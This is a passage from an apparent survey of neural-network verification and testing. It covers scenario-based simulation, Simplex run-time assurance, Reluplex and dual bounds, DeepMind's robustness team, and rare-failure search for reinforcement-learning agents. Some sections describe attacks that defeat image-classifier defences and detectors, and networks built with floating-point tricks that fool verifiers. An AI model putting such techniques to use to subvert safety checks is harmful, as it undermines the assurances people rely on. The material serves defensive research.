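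Fremont and colleagues write that a 14 per cent failure rate is "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. The percentages also depend on the mix of scenes in the Scenic program, which weights every hour from 6 am to 6 pm equally, and are not estimates of how often a real aircraft would stray.

### From the simulator to a real road

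In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked whether failures found in simulation recur on a track. They used a Lincoln car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and built a detailed digital copy of the site's streets. In the test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The test varies when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, which is only 0.4 metres beyond the front bumper.

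Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2 per cent violated the requirement. The team chose seven tests for the track, two that had failed in simulation and five that had passed, and used a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so the team completed only 23 runs.

The two tests that failed in simulation produced unsafe behaviour in 5 of 8 track runs, including a collision with the dummy. The five that passed in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 runs. If the simulator's results were unrelated to the track results, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred experiments. But this calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they were repeats of seven hand-picked tests, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The results support using simulation to choose which tests to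 run on a track, but provide little evidence about failures that the simulator misses.

The exception among the passing tests was a near miss. The simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real one came within 1.94 metres. To measure how far the simulation differed from the track, the team simulated four track runs again using the recorded timings. At the worst point, the simulated and real paths differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, in a measure that combines errors in place and time. If the difference were small enough, engineers could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road, but Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough.

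They also looked for the cause of each of the six unsafe runs. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, its planner switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking. A proof about the image network would not have covered most of these failures, which is a good reason to state the requirement for the whole car.

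### A verified backup

Testing will leave some failures undiscovered, so the group also worked on run-time assurance, which protects a machine while it is in use. The usual design, the Simplex architecture, has two controllers. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally operates the machine. A simpler safe controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine out of danger. A decision module checks the machine's state at regular intervals and switches between the two as needed.

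*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is a programming framework for robots of this kind. Its decision module runs every Δ seconds and checks whether any possible command could make the robot unsafe within the next 2Δ seconds. If so, the module hands control to the safe controller. The check covers two intervals because one may pass before the next check, and the safe controller needs time to act.

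Their drone's battery is a simple example. Suppose landing from the greatest permitted height uses at most 12 per cent of the charge, and the drone can use at most 1 per cent in 2Δ. The decision module must then start a landing once the charge falls below 13 per cent. To prevent constant switching, it returns control to the advanced controller only when the charge is above 85 per cent.

Desai and colleagues proved that a machine built this way never leaves its safe region if three conditions hold. The safe controller must keep the machine in that region indefinitely. When the advanced controller takes over again, the machine must be in a state from which no command could take it out of the region within 2Δ. Every component must also run on schedule. The proof depends on which commands the advanced controller can give, but not on how that controller works.

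On a short simulated course, the drone took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, 24 with the safe controller alone, and 14 with the combination. The advanced controller alone sometimes caused collisions. The team then simulated 104 hours of flight. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time, and the safe controllers stepped in and prevented a potential failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched to the safe controller, but the computer did not run it soon enough, which violated the third condition. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system, which keeps to strict deadlines, would prevent these crashes.

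The experiment also assumed fixed, known obstacles, no wind and reliable estimates of the drone's position. The last assumption is a serious limitation for learned perception. All the TaxiNet failures that the Berkeley team retested came from the network's estimate of the aircraft's position, and a decision module that relied on the same estimate would not have switched controllers. Simplex can contain a bad learned controller, but containing bad learned perception requires another source of information that engineers can trust.

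### From counterexamples to probabilities

Other researchers have also used Scenic. *VAST* (2026) uses it to test the open-source driving software Autoware, because one Scenic program can generate many scenarios, while the 1.x versions of OpenSCENARIO, the industry's standard format, are meant for fixed ones. *ScenicRules* (2026) is a driving benchmark built from Scenic programs. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well language models of different sizes write code for driving scenarios.

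The Berkeley group and its collaborators have meanwhile moved from finding failures to estimating how likely they are. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, point out that falsification gives no such estimate. Statistical model checking does, by running *n* random simulations and counting how many pass. With 95 per cent confidence, the measured pass rate is within

√(ln 40 / 2*n*)

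of the true rate for that distribution of scenes. For 1,000 runs this is 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.43 points takes 100,000 runs, so small probabilities are expensive to establish.

ScenicProver reduces the number of simulations needed by combining simulation with proof. In its main example, a braking system measures the distance to the car ahead with three sensors and uses the middle reading. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if the air is clear. The third sensor, a camera with a neural network, has no guarantee. When the radar and laser are both accurate, the middle reading must be accurate whatever the camera's reading, because it is either one of their readings or lies between them. The engineer can prove this and use the simulations to test narrow vehicles and bad weather. With the same amount of computation,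 Vin and colleagues obtained a stronger probabilistic guarantee than by testing the whole system. It still depends on the manufacturers' guarantees and on how well the Scenic program represents real driving.

Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, extended VerifAI to reuse simulations. They simulated a car 1,000 times on each of four pieces of road (a straight, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout) and combined the results to estimate how it would do on routes it had never driven. The method gives more weight to runs that begin the way cars leave the previous piece. They compared it with direct simulation on 28 combinations of route and requirement. For a rule against driving too slowly for too long, the two estimates differed by at most 5.4 percentage points, not much more than the sampling error.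 The gap reached 11.6 points for a requirement about sustained steering on a route with its pieces in random order. Cars entered some of those pieces in states that the separate simulations had rarely covered, and weighting could not make up for the missing runs.

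## How can a property of a neural network be proved?

Simulation can estimate how often a machine fails, but a proof has to cover every input in a region. There are usually infinitely many inputs, so a verifier calculates limits on the network's output instead of running the network on each one.

Take a network with one input, *x*, and two ReLU nodes, whose output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

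Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The second node gives zero when *x* is positive, and the first gives zero when *x* is negative. The output is therefore the absolute value of *x*, so its true maximum is 1 and the requirement holds. But a verifier needs a method that also works for networks with thousands of nodes, where nobody can find the maximum by inspection.

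### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation finds a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. Here *x* and −*x* both lie between −1 and 1, so each node's output lies between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. The upper limit of 2 is correct, but it is too high to prove that *y* is at most 1.5, because the calculation treats the two nodes as independent when they can never both be positive.

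Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ, halfway between the limits, and its radius *r*, half the distance between them. A linear layer with weights *W* and constants *b* turns these into

μ′ = *W*μ + *b* and *r*′ = |*W*|*r*,

where |*W*| is the table of weights without its minus signs. The new limits are μ′ − *r*′ and μ′ + *r*′. For example, let one value lie between 1 and 3 and another between 0 and 4, and let a node compute the first minus twice the second, plus 1. The centre is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1 and the radius is 1 + 4 = 5, which gives limits of −6 and 4. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the verifier simply applies it to both limits and gets 0 and 4.

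The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Some of the looseness in its limits is easy to avoid. Suppose that in a robustness proof the right label's score is *h* + 1 and a wrong label's score is *h*, where *h* lies between 0 and 5. Calculated separately, the limits are 1 to 6 for the right label and 0 to 5 for the wrong one, so they don't rule out the wrong label scoring 4 higher. Subtracting the formulas first shows that the right label always scores 1 higher. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last layer with the requirement before they calculate the final limits. Errors still accumulate in the earlier layers, and the limits for an ordinary network are often too wide to prove anything, although engineers can train a network to keep them narrow.

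### Splitting into cases

A verifier can prove that *y* is at most 1.5 by treating positive and negative inputs separately. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the first node outputs at most 1. The second node's input is between −1 and 0, so it outputs 0, and *y* is at most 1. The same argument with the nodes' roles swapped covers *x* between −1 and 0, so the bound holds for every input.

The same idea works for any ReLU network. Once the verifier has fixed which side of zero each node's input lies on, the network is linear, and standard algorithms for linear problems can settle that case exactly. But *n* nodes can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of sides, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes.

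Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this difficulty is inherent, showing that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but a fast method that always determined whether one exists would also quickly solve many other problems for which every known algorithm can take exponentially long.

Their argument turns a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*p* or *q* or *s*", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU node can compute the clause as

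1 − ReLU(1 − *p* − *q* − *s*),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if all are false. The results for *n* clauses add up to *n* exactly when every clause is true. Anyone who could quickly determine whether the network can output *n* could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identifies flaws in this proof. One concerns the inputs, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network must reject values such as 1/2. Katz and colleagues added a check that computes max(0, δ − *p*) + max(0, *p* − 1 + δ) for a very small δ and requires the result to lie between 0 and δ. At *p* = 1/2 both terms are zero, so the check wrongly accepts the value. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof, so the result stands. They also showed that the problem remains just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.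 The difficulty comes from the ReLU nodes. If their number stays below a fixed limit, the running time grows only moderately with the rest of the network.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a network that engineers actually want to verify may be much easier.

### How Reluplex avoids most of the splits

Reluplex searches for a counterexample to the property, and proves the property if it can rule out every possible counterexample. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems that starts with a candidate solution that violates some constraints and repairs it step by step.

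The algorithm represents each ReLU node by two variables, one for the value that enters the node and one for the value that leaves it. During the search, these two are allowed to disagree. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network that has the same form as the one above. Let *a* and *b* be the values entering its two nodes and *A* and *B* the values leaving them. A real run satisfies

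*a* = *x*, *b* = −*x*, *A* = ReLU(*a*), *B* = ReLU(*b*) and *y* = *A* + *B*.

The task is to find an *x* between 0 and 1 for which *y* is at least 0.5. In simplified form, the search runs as follows:

1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises *y* to 0.5.
2. Now *y* no longer equals *A* + *B*. The algorithm raises *A* to 0.5.
3. This breaks the ReLU relation, because *a* is still 0. The algorithm raises *a* to 0.5.
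4. To restore the two remaining equations, it sets *x* to 0.5 and *b* to −0.5.
5. ReLU(−0.5) is 0, which is already the value of *B*. Everything now agrees, and *x* = 0.5 is a solution.

The algorithm found it without splitting. But if it looks for an *x* between −1 and 1 that makes *y* at least 1.5, no series of repairs can succeed, and it eventually has to split. It first assumes that *a* is at least 0. Then *x* is also at least 0, *b* is at most 0, and *B* must be 0. This makes *y* equal to *a*, which is at most 1, so *y* can't reach 1.5. Assuming that *a* is at most 0 leads to a contradiction in the same way. One split settles both nodes, so the proof needs two cases instead of four.

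On larger networks, Reluplex splits on a node only after five attempts to repair it. It also repeatedly recalculates the limits on every variable, which often shows that a node's input can lie on only one side of zero. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the nodes settled all the others. When the algorithm reaches a contradiction, it identifies the earlier split that caused it and can undo several splits at once.

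### The collision-avoidance networks

The main test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes and worried that this was too much for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

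Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out errors at inputs between those tested.

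Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, some of them on many networks:

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
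| Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
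| Intruder nearby, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| Far-away intruder, after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing. The first requirement needed roughly 37,000 splits per proved network, a tiny number beside 2³⁰⁰.

The 35 counterexamples to the second requirement were harmless. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which the team decided was acceptable, so the requirement was wrong. The single counterexample after "weak left" was a real error, because the network's advice for that input disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

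The proofs cover less than the short descriptions suggest. For example, "straight ahead and approaching" means an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of the aircraft's heading, with the two aircraft flying at more than 980 and 960 feet per second. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second. None of the ten requirements is that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues point out that to prove this, engineers would have to combine these results with an analysis of how the aircraft move.

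Running times also rose steeply with the size of the region. Checking whether the advice stays the same for all inputs near one chosen input took 6 seconds for a perturbation radius of 0.01, about 22 minutes for 0.05 and 4 hours for 0.1. Proving robustness for all inputs at once requires two copies of the network side by side, and succeeded only on small networks.

Reluplex was still a large advance over general-purpose tools. On eight simple questions about two of the networks, it found every answer within 93 seconds. The best of five other solvers answered three when given four hours per question. All eight questions asked for an input that existed, so the comparison measures how quickly the tools find examples, not how quickly they prove that none exists.

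Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, note that the developers of ACAS Xu chose many small networks over one large one because of hardware limits, and that this happened to make verification easier. They also found that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones.

### Relaxation and duality

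Reluplex is complete, but a single proof about 300 nodes could take two days. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, gave up completeness to handle larger networks and more kinds of node. Their method, developed at DeepMind, is based on the largest possible violation of the requirement. In the example, this is the maximum of *y* − 1.5, and the requirement holds if it is zero or less. Finding the exact maximum is as hard as before, so the method computes an upper limit on it, which is easier. If the upper limit is zero or less, the requirement is proved.

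One way to get such a limit is relaxation, a form of over-approximation that makes the problem easier to solve. For inputs *z* between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). Therefore ReLU(*z*) ≤ (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both nodes gives

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1.

This proves the requirement without any splitting. Intervals could not do so because they ignore how each node's output depends on *x*, while the straight lines keep enough of that dependence for *x* to cancel. The relaxed problem is convex, so an algorithm that keeps improving its answer cannot get stuck at a false maximum. But the relaxed problem allows outputs that the network never produces, such as *y* = 1 at *x* = 0. Over many layers, such errors can make the limit too high to be useful.

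Dvijotham and colleagues compute their limit through duality. They cut the connections between layers and add a price for every mismatch. In the example, *a*, *b* and *x* may now vary independently between −1 and 1, and the task is to maximise

ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(*b*) + λ(*a* − *x*) + λ(*b* + *x*),

where λ is the price. (In general each connection has its own price, but one is enough here.) The terms with *x* cancel. What remains is ReLU(*a*) + λ*a* and the same expression for *b*, which the program can maximise separately. The maximum of each is either 1 + λ, at the upper end of the range, or −λ, at the lower end. Doubling the larger of these gives the upper limit on *y*:

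| Price λ | Upper limit on *y* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 |
| −1/4 | 1.5 |
| −1/2 | 1 |

All four limits are valid. In any real run of the network, *a* equals *x* and *b* equals −*x*, so both mismatches are zero and the expression equals *y*, whatever multiplier is applied to the mismatches. The maximisation covers all these real runs as well as many impossible ones, so its result cannot be lower than the true maximum. Mathematicians call this weak duality. A badly chosen multiplier can make the limit too high to be useful, but the limit still holds. A program can therefore start with any multipliers, improve them step by step, and stop as soon as the limit is low enough or time runs out.

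Setting the dual method's Lagrange multipliers to zero gives the interval bound, and *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) uses this correspondence to compare the two methods. For ReLU networks in general, the best multipliers give the same bound as a linear relaxation that Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017. Unlike Reluplex, the dual method also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

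Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, allowing 300 seconds for each combination of an image and a wrong label. The proofs gave an upper limit on the share of images that an attacker could get misclassified, and attacks gave a lower limit. For handwritten-digit classifiers with smooth activation functions, the two limits nearly matched when each pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. The team also obtained what they believed were the first useful bounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, though they called the quality of that network "rather poor". Other groups had proved robustness on digits for changes of about 26 levels, but only for networks that they had trained with such proofs in mind.

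### Other shapes, and random noise

Abstract interpretation, an established way of analysing ordinary programs, generalises the interval method. The verifier passes a whole shape through the network, rather than separate limits for each value, and the shape is certain to contain every possible set of values. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the choice of shape with the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) and a layer whose first output is twice the first coordinate minus the second. This output must stay at or above −2. A box around the points, which is equivalent to using intervals, gives a range of −3 to 3, which is too wide to prove the requirement. The tightest polygon around them gives −1 to 2, which proves it, but such shapes take a lot of computation in high dimensions. AI2 can use zonotopes, symmetrical shapes that offer a compromise between precision and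 computation, and it analysed networks with up to 53,000 nodes.

Randomized smoothing, by contrast, uses only the network's outputs, not its internal calculations. In the version that *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) introduced, a program adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and picks the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the labels. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the most common label has a 90 per cent share, no change with a Euclidean length below 0.64 can alter the result. For a digit of 784 pixels, this covers changes of up to about 0.023 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee applies to the most common label under noise, not to the original network's output, and it holds only with high probability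 because the program estimates the 90 per cent from a sample.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most of these proofs concern a function of real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, since subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1 in single precision too.

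Verifiers can also make rounding errors. Reluplex used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues concede that this does not guarantee soundness. The ACAS Xu results are therefore strong evidence rather than proofs in the strictest sense.

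Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that false proofs can be found deliberately. They dimmed an image until a complete verifier, MIPVerify, only just declared it robust, and took from the verifier the permitted variant that came closest to changing the label. They then altered this variant by tiny random amounts until the real network misclassified it, although MIPVerify had declared that no permitted variant would be misclassified. They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of running the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

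Jia and Rinard looked for images at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so 82 out of 320 is weak evidence of how often ordinary proofs fail. They warn that leaving a safety margin, such as proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because whoever supplies the network can enlarge the rounding errors. For instance, adding a layer that multiplies a score by ten million turns a difference in the seventh decimal place into a whole unit.

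Szász and colleagues took this further by building networks that behave differently on different machines. A sum like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ can serve as a hidden switch. It comes to 0 on one computer and 1 on another, where it changes the labels. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such attacks. Some verifiers, including DeepZ, already allow for rounding. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepZ as sound for floating-point arithmetic. According to Szász and colleagues, such verifiers correctly bound the real-number result, but the deployed network may compute something different. Parallel hardware may even add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

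One remedy is to restrict the network to numbers coarse enough that the program can round away any error. Another is to verify the code that actually runs, usually written in C, as the seL4 team did for its kernel. This requires engineers to specify details they normally leave open. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, records too few of these details for such a proof.

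## What did DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI team do?

The team searched trained networks for hidden failures, trained networks to avoid them, and developed ways to prove that none remained. Pushmeet Kohli, previously a director of research at Microsoft Research, joined DeepMind in 2017 and led the team. In the podcast interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said he soon came to see stress-testing DeepMind's techniques as extremely important, and that the company's founders agreed. By the time of the interview, he was also running DeepMind's science programme, which included its work on protein structure.

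The group had seven members in March 2019 and went by several names. Kohli called it the "safe and robust AI team" and the "machine learning safety team", and the group's own blog post used "Robust and Verified Deep Learning group". The name "Robust and Verified AI team" appears in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Neural Network Verification*, the abstract of a 2021 talk by group member Krishnamurthy Dvijotham.

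DeepMind also had a technical safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could in principle solve any problem. Kohli called the two groups "sister teams" that worked closely together and shared techniques. His own team dealt with problems in systems that people were already building, while the AGI team dealt with very hard problems that he expected to arrive within a few years. He thought both teams were asking largely the same question, whether a system does what people want. But he stressed that a system with one job needs only a limited vocabulary for its requirements, while nobody knew what language would work for a system that can take on any task.

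Kohli also disagreed that safety work holds back progress, and compared it to wearing a seat belt. He said that someone without a seat belt will probably complete a one-kilometre drive, but that someone wearing one is more likely to complete a drive around the world.

### The three tasks

On 28 March 2019, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues set out the team's programme in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*. They define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, so a network can do very well on its test data and still have bugs. In their example, a classifier recognises a photograph of a sloth with more than 99 per cent confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2 of the 255 brightness levels), it labels the picture a race car with the same confidence. Other specifications might forbid catastrophic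 failures or require predictions to obey the laws of physics.

The post divides the work into three tasks:

1. Test whether a network is consistent with its specifications, by searching for the worst cases.
2. Train networks to be consistent with them. The team did this by calculating interval bounds during training.
3. Prove that a network is consistent with them for every input in question, for example with the dual method.

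Kohli saw one reason for optimism about the third task. A conventional program contains many kinds of operation, and a verifier must model how each of them transforms a set of possible values. A neural network repeats a few simple operations, so each step is easier to analyze. But there may be a great many steps. Kohli and colleagues mention networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, and acknowledge that existing verifiers did not easily scale to modern systems. Testing could already be applied to much larger systems, and the team's first findings were about serious flaws in how other researchers tested theirs.

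### Why weak attacks mislead

If an attack on a classifier finds no harmful change to an image, either the classifier is robust or the search was poor. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, introduced a measure of the difference. Let *L* be the share of images for which some permitted change causes an error, and let *L*′ be the share for which a particular attack finds one. The classifier's "obscurity" to that attack is

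*L* − *L*′.

Obscurity is never negative, because an attack cannot find errors that do not exist. Suppose 90 of 100 images have a harmful change within the perturbation radius, and the attack finds it for 25 of them. The developer will report 75 per cent accuracy under attack, but the true figure is 10 per cent.

The usual attack calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the classifier's scores, moves every pixel a little in the direction that makes an error more likely, and repeats. Some defences disable this calculation without fixing the classifier's errors. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers off, so the scores change in jumps. Between jumps the slope is zero, which gives the attack no direction in which to move the pixels.

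Uesato and colleagues got around this with SPSA, an older optimisation method that needs only the classifier's outputs. It nudges all the pixels at once, each randomly up or down, and compares the result with that of the opposite nudge. The nudges are large enough to cross from one stair to the next. Suppose the right label's lead over the others is 3*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are two pixels. Raising both by one unit adds 4 to the lead, so the first estimate of the slopes is (4, 4). Raising *a* and lowering *b* adds 2, so the second estimate is (2, −2). The average is (3, 1), which matches the true slopes, so the attack lowers both pixels. A real image needs many more nudges, which makes the method far slower than the usual attack.

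The team tested five defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The first column of results comes from their own reruns of the kind of attack that the defence's inventors had used:

| Defence | Images and largest change | Accuracy under original kind of attack | Accuracy under stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend: alters the image to resemble the training data | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 75% | 10% |
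| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 levels | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 levels | 36% | 1% |
| A network that removes noise from the image | ImageNet, 2 levels | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training: trains the classifier on attacked images | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 47% | No meaningful drop |

SPSA defeated the first two defenses, and ordinary gradient-based attacks defeated the next two once the team aimed them at the right target. The noise-removing network had withstood more than 100 attacks to win a competition, but those attackers had no access to it. In a more demanding test, its inventors had tested the defended classifier on images that fooled the undefended one. Uesato and colleagues instead treated the noise remover and the classifier as one network and attacked that.

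A method for detecting attacked images also failed against attacks designed to evade it. The method flags any image to which a separate model of the training data assigns a low probability. It caught 99.7 per cent of attacked images while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of normal ones, but it caught none when the team searched for images that would both fool the classifier and receive a high probability from that model.

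The team had suspected four of the five defences because of how they worked, and those four failed. Adversarial training, which the team had not suspected, held up. This is decent evidence that a developer can spot an untrustworthy evaluation in advance, but the five defences were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common the problem was. Another group published similar results while Uesato and colleagues were finishing their paper. A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers had quickly shown most papers proposing defences to be incorrect.

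### Why random testing misses rare failures

The team then applied the same idea to reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to act in an environment. Developers usually evaluate an agent by running it on randomly chosen episodes, such as drives on different tracks, and averaging its scores. This works badly when one failure can outweigh a great many successes.

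If an agent fails with probability *p* in each episode, the probability that it passes *n* random episodes in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an agent fails on average once in 100,000 episodes, a test of 100,000 episodes has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 300,000 episodes, or in general about 3/*p*, where *p* is the probability of failure per episode.

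*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (December 2018), by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, gives the example of a company that considers one accident worse than the loss of 100 million miles of safe driving. To be 95 per cent confident that its car meets that standard, the company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without an accident.

The same difficulty arose in the team's simulations. The team trained agents to control a humanoid body with 21 joint movements, starting from various standing poses, and counted a fall as a failure. For the median agent, random testing took 110,000 episodes to find the first fall. A 95 per cent chance of finding one would have required more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training. Developers usually test agents much less than they train them. A test of 10,000 episodes would have found no falls about nine times out of ten.

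### Training a program to predict failures

The team's remedy was to train a second neural network to predict, from the starting conditions of an episode, how likely the agent is to fail. The search for failures then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random starting conditions.
2. Use the predictor to estimate the probability of failure for each one. This takes almost no time, because the agent does not have to run.
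3. Run the agent from the starting conditions with the highest estimate.
4. If it succeeds, draw a new batch and repeat.

The predictor needs examples of failure to learn from, but a good agent rarely fails. One of the humanoid agents fell once in 150,000 episodes, so even 300,000 more episodes would have produced only about two examples. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on records of the agent's training, when it was weaker and fell often. The predictor also receives the stage of training each record comes from, so it can learn how the risk changes as the agent improves. The records already existed, so collecting them took no extra time.

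The team tried this on five humanoid agents and five agents that drove a simulated car, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure and the starting condition was the shape of the track. They compared it with random testing and with a simple alternative, which was to replay the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. The median numbers of episodes before the first failure were:

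| Task | Random testing | Replaying old failures | Using the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | None found | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

For the median agent, the predictor reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 in the humanoid task. Replaying situations where an agent had failed before revealed no failures for any of the driving agents or for one of the humanoid agents, since an agent can learn to handle all of those situations and still fail in similar ones.

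The method reduced testing time by a smaller factor than it reduced the number of episodes. Random testing took 77 hours to find a fall. The search with the predictor took 6 minutes, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes. Including training, the method was about 61 times as fast. Kohli and colleagues wrote in the 2019 post that the team could detect in minutes failures that would otherwise take days, but they left out the training time.

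The predictor's main weakness is that it depends on the finished agent failing in roughly the same situations as its earlier versions, only less often. If an agent starts failing in a new way late in training, the predictor will have few examples of that failure and may steer the search elsewhere. Like the Berkeley group's searches, the method finds only failures that the simulator can reproduce.

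### From finding failures to estimating their rate

Falsification doesn't estimate how often failures happen, so the team also used the predictor for importance sampling. They tested risky situations more often than they naturally arise and gave each failure correspondingly less weight.

Suppose 1 per cent of starting poses are awkward, and the agent falls from 1 in 1,000 of those and never from the rest. Its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so a random test of 10,000 episodes will most likely record no falls. If the tester starts half of the episodes from awkward poses, about 5 of the 10,000 will end in a fall. Awkward poses are 50 times as common in this test as in normal use, so the tester counts each fall as one fiftieth of a fall. The total is about 0.1 falls in 10,000 episodes, which matches the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

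Uesato and colleagues proved that weighting each starting condition by the square root of its failure probability gives the most precise estimate. If one pose is 100 times as likely to lead to failure as another, it should therefore appear 10 times as often, relative to their normal frequencies. Real predictors of failure are imperfect, so in practice they adjusted this rule by trial and error.

The team measured how many episodes each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95 per cent of the time. Driving took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 without it. The humanoid took 15,000 with the predictor and about 510,000 without it. A poor predictor does not bias the average result, as long as every starting condition has some chance of selection, but it can make individual tests inaccurate. If the predictor rates a dangerous pose as almost safe, most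 tests will not include that pose and will give too low a failure rate, while an occasional test will include it and give far too high a rate.

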